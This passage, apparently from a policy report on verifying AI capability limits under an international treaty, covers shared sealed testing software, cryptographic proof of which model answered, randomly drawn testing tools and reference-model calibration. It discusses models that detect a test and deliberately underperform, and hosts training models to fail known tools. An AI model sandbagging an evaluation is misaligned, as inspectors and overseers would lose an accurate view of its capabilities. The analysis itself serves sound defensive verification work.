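The parties could instead certify one program that runs the model in a sealed computer, and each state could score the records with its own software. The host would then have to examine only one foreign program with access to its weights. With ten states, the shared program would need ten checks, and each state could change its scoring software whenever it liked.

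This would expose a biased scoring program but not a fault in the program that ran the model, so the parties should focus their joint review on that program.

The inspecting state would also need to know that the right model produced the records. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for this. A company commits to a particular model, then attaches to each response a proof that this model produced it. The announcement suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A treaty could require the host state to release a model under the same commitment used in the test, so that the state could not submit a weaker model for testing. The method would not help against a model that detects the test and underperforms, because the proof would correctly show that the right model gave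 the weak answers.

### Choosing a tool at random

The parties could approve several testing tools and draw one at random just before each test, as inspectors do with copies of a radiation detector. They could use a coin-flip protocol so that neither side controlled the draw. If one of five approved tools were rigged, it would decide the result only 20 percent of the time. Drawing two tools and running both on the same tasks would be safer still. The rigged tool would be drawn 40 percent of the time, but its results could always be compared with those of a tool that was not rigged.

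A random draw is a weaker defence against training, because the host state has examined all five tools and can train its model to do badly on each of them. The draw helps much more if the inspecting state can add secret tasks to whichever tool is chosen.

Drawing the tool at random also makes the treaty less consistent. One tool may elicit a model's abilities better than another, so a model near the limit could pass or fail depending on which tool was drawn. The treaty would have to forbid a second draw at the host's request, or the host could keep asking until it got a lenient tool. Five tools for ten states would need 45 checks, half as many as ten national tools but over four times as many as one tool.

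### Reference models

Every arrangement would work better if the parties could test their harnesses on something with a known score. The simplest reference is a script that takes the model's place and answers exactly 200 of 400 tasks correctly and the rest incorrectly. A harness that reports anything other than 50 percent has a fault. Like the control samples that chemical weapons inspectors send to laboratories, the script can reveal a mistake that two tools share. It will not show whether a prompt gets the best performance from a real model.

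To check a harness's scoring for errors, the parties need real models from both countries, with weights that both sides have and preferably with abilities close to the treaty limit. If a harness scored all of them 3 points lower than expected, the parties could fix the cause or add 3 points to its future results.

Such a correction adds its own random error. If the parties estimated the correction from 400 tasks, the standard error of a corrected 400-task score would rise from 2.5 points to 3.5. With 6,400 calibration tasks, it would rise only to 2.6. A careful calibration therefore takes far more tasks than the test, but the parties can reuse the result as long as the harness and the models stay similar.

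Nobody knows a real model's best possible score, so its "known" ability is only the best result anyone has achieved. If every team has missed the same ability, the scores from all the tools will match but be too low. The parties could check for this by training one reference model to do badly on a familiar test, as a dishonest host might, and seeing which tools still bring out its real ability.

A rigged harness might recognise a published reference model and score it correctly, then produce false scores for the host's new model. The inspecting state could make this harder by keeping a few reference models private until the day of calibration and mixing their unnamed records with those of other models.
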